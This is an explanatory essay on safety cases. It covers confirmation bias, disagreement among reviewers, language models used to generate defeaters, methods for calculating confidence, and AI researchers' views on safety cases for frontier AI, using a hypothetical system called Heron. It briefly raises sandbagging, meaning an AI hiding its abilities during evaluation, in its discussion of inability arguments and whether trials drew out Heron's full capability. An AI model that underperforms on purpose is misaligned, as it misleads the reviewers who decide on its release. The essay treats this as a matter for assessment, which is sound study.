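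The standard example is the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. The official review, quoted in Hawkins (2025), *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, found that it was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". This shows that a safety case can fail badly, but careless work could produce the same errors without bias. More generally, Greenwell and colleagues left fallacies about refuting an opponent out of their list because safety cases seldom contain refutations. An argument that never addresses an opposing view is at least vulnerable to the bias that Leveson describes.

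Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Hobbs's own experiment tested whether the notation people use affects the structure of their argument.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the British offshore regime and designed the Australian one, disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011). He points out that Leveson gave no source, and that major accidents are too rare for anyone to isolate the effect of safety cases easily. Because these accidents are so rare, he also cannot show that safety cases work.

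Wilkinson, however, accepts the warning about confirmation bias. He answers that a well-paid and capable regulator must challenge the case rigorously. This shifts the burden to the reviewers, so its success depends on how well they can find what the writers overlooked.

Other engineers doubt that safety cases are unusually prone to confirmation bias. In a mailing-list discussion of *The Next Accident Awaits*, one engineer who had used a safety case on a three-year rail project with 50 people agreed entirely about confirmation bias, but thought it was common under every form of regulation. Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported seeing no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases. He knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment both to a safety-case regulator and for civil aircraft certification.

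Researchers could run a good experiment on those companies by comparing the objections that the two groups of assessors raised about the same equipment. Leveson's explanation of how bias enters a safety case is plausible, but nobody has made such a comparison or shown that the bias is worse than it would be under detailed rules.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

One remedy is to require people to search for defeaters, and several research groups have tried using language models for this. A model has no career that depends on the product, and it can produce a long list in minutes. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reports two tests of one such tool. In the first, three reviewers assessed 171 model-generated defeaters. About 52 per cent included a concrete description of the doubt, where it applied and why it mattered, and about 5 per cent could not be fixed because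 they were irrelevant or incoherent.

In the second test, eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety cases and added about 32 per cent of its suggestions. About 23 per cent of the defeaters were found only by people and 30 per cent only by the model. If both figures are shares of the same total, both found slightly less than half of the defeaters. This suggests that a model is more useful as an extra reviewer than as a replacement for one. Viger gives no statistic for how far the three reviewers agreed, although they decide what counts as a good defeater.

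Viger argues that this use of AI is fairly safe because an invented defeater creates false doubt, which makes engineers too cautious rather than too confident. That is true of each defeater individually, but a reviewer who has to dismiss 40 bad objections has less time to think of a good one that the AI missed, and may feel that the search for objections is already done.

NASA researchers Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman are more sceptical. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), they reviewed 14 works on the subject. Eight described a test of the method's effectiveness, and six of those tests checked whether a model could reproduce something people had written. In one of these tests, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and completely matched more than half of the defeaters on the human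 list.

Graydon and Lehman object that the model may have seen the published examples during training, and that these were small academic examples unlike a full safety case. Comparing the model with one human list also assumes that the list is right. In the aircraft spacing case, B found only 4 of the 15 faults on A's list, so B would have failed by that standard, yet B also found 14 faults that A did not. Models have improved a lot since these tests, so the scores are out of date, but it is still unclear what to compare a model with.

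Graydon and Lehman also want to know how well people supervise a model's output, which is a different task from finding defeaters. They suggest comparing the model with cheaper aids, such as a printed checklist of common defeaters.

A counter-case requires more of the reviewer than a list of doubts, because the doubts have to add up to a reason to refuse approval. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wrote three counter-cases. *Safety Cases*, the 2024 paper by Clymer and co-authors, proposed a similar document called a risk case, which officials would read alongside the developer's argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were originally proposed to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That is a reason to be cautious about requiring a risk case for every product. An exercise is an easy way to find out whether writing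 one changes anybody's verdict.

The simplest precaution is for reviewers to judge alone before they discuss the case. This stops the first confident speaker from biasing the others, though it cannot remove a bias they already share. It also leaves a record of their disagreement. If A and B had read the whole-airspace case together, they might have produced a single list of ten faults, and nobody would have known how incomplete it was.

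### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers hope to make reviewers more consistent by calculating confidence in the top claim from confidence in the evidence. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods. Five use Bayesian belief networks, in which the analyst estimates how likely each claim is for every combination of true and false claims beneath it, and software calculates the rest. Six use related theories that separate disbelief from ignorance. A reviewer with no evidence about sandbagging can then record complete uncertainty, while one with conflicting evidence can record some belief and some disbelief. The remaining method takes a weighted average.

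The proponents mostly supported their methods with a single example that gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and found cases where nine of the methods gave implausible answers:

- *Good evidence hid bad evidence.* In one argument, engineers had dealt with 21 hazards, and confidence in the system's safety was 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, confidence fell only to 0.765, and the method still accepted the system.
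- *Relabelling changed the answer.* They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. Confidence fell from 0.765 to 0.079.
- *A crucial doubt hardly mattered.* Under another method, an analyst who was 99.9 per cent sure that the list of hazards was complete ended up 90 per cent confident in safety. An analyst who was 0.1 per cent sure ended up 86 per cent confident.

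Graydon and Holloway object that nobody has shown that ordinary analysts get trustworthy results from methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument, and that decision-makers may trust a figure too much because it is precise. They do not claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong. The evidence supporting the methods was thin. In one survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate, but they had only watched a presentation about it. Graydon and Holloway wanted researchers to test whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar answers. A method that fails this test is not measuring confidence, but passing does not show that a method is right, since one that always returned "medium" would pass.

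AI researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Barrett and co-authors, reports that attaching probabilities to an inability argument about cyberattacks was hard, though the attempt helped to improve the argument. The paper proposes a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, read one another's reasons anonymously and then revise their estimates. Language models play all the experts in this version. This makes the procedure easy to repeat, but copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so close agreement among them would be much weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training.

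Even a sound calculation can leave two reviewers in false agreement. Suppose two reviewers must be 90 per cent confident before they let Heron go on sale. They estimate the three sub-claims in order, each time assuming that the earlier ones are true:

| Sub-claim | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The trials drew out the best that Heron can do | 75% | 98% |
| Heron lacks the ability now | 98% | 98% |
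| Heron will not gain it within twelve months | 98% | 75% |
| All three are true | 72% | 72% |

Both reviewers refuse, and their totals are the same. The developer concludes that they agree and pays a second outside team to test Heron harder. The results raise the first reviewer's confidence in the trials to 95 per cent and the second's to 99 per cent. The first reviewer's total rises to 91 per cent, which is enough. The second's rises to only 73 per cent, because that reviewer was worried about better tools and prompts, which the developer has not addressed.

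### What AI researchers said when asked

In late 2025, someone who had written an introduction to AI safety cases informally consulted researchers in the field by email about whether the cases were worth the effort. The writer did not report how many people received the questions. The clearest direct answers came from Joshua Clymer, the lead author of two of the papers behind the published sketches, and an anonymous expert. The writer collected many of the other opinions from papers and posts.

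Clymer expected most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Writing safety cases had made him consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to matter in use. But he thought publishing a full case was not worth the work for now, and preferred that companies report the risks they observe. The anonymous expert wanted developers to have to justify releasing a model, but thought developers could rarely claim outright that a system was safe and that the right level of confidence was hard to determine.

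Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worried that writing safety cases would harm researchers' judgment by making them argue that a model is safe. Leveson raised the same objection. Feakins and colleagues recognise this as an old debate in safety engineering and answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development.

The questions went to people who already worked on safety cases, so the answers cannot show what AI experts in general believe, but they are useful as a list of arguments. Clymer and Greenblatt also make opposite predictions about how writing a safety case affects its writer, and a mock safety case could test them. Half of a group of engineers would write the case for Heron and the other half the case against, and then everyone would privately estimate the risk. If the engineers who wrote the case for Heron gave much lower estimates, Greenblatt's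 worry would be justified.

### Reading one panel's verdict

Unanimous approval of a safety case is weaker evidence when reviewers defer to one another than when they work separately. In the whole-airspace case, each reviewer found between 40 and 50 per cent of the estimated faults. Suppose three officials review Heron's file, and each has a 45 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw. If they work separately, all three miss it about 17 per cent of the time (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). If two of them defer to the third, the panel misses it 55 per cent of the time.

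Having reviewers read the file separately does not help them find a danger it never mentions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, attribute the failures of modern aircraft systems to mistakes in the safety requirements, which can leave out a hazard, and none to the later checks that a system meets those requirements. Reviewers of Heron should therefore list the ways it might cause harm before they open the developer's file. Otherwise they may check every claim in the file without noticing that a hazard is missing.

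A refusal that comes with a reason can be more informative than an approval. If one official objects that the simulated networks lacked old equipment, the developer can check whether that is true, even if the other two officials didn't notice it. But a correct objection may not be enough to make the agency refuse Heron, so the developer also needs to know how other officials would weigh it.

A second panel could provide this. If the agency cannot spare the staff for one, it could return a disguised copy of the file to the original reviewers several months later. If they then approve the case they had refused, the developer should not spend another six months trying to satisfy their first verdict.
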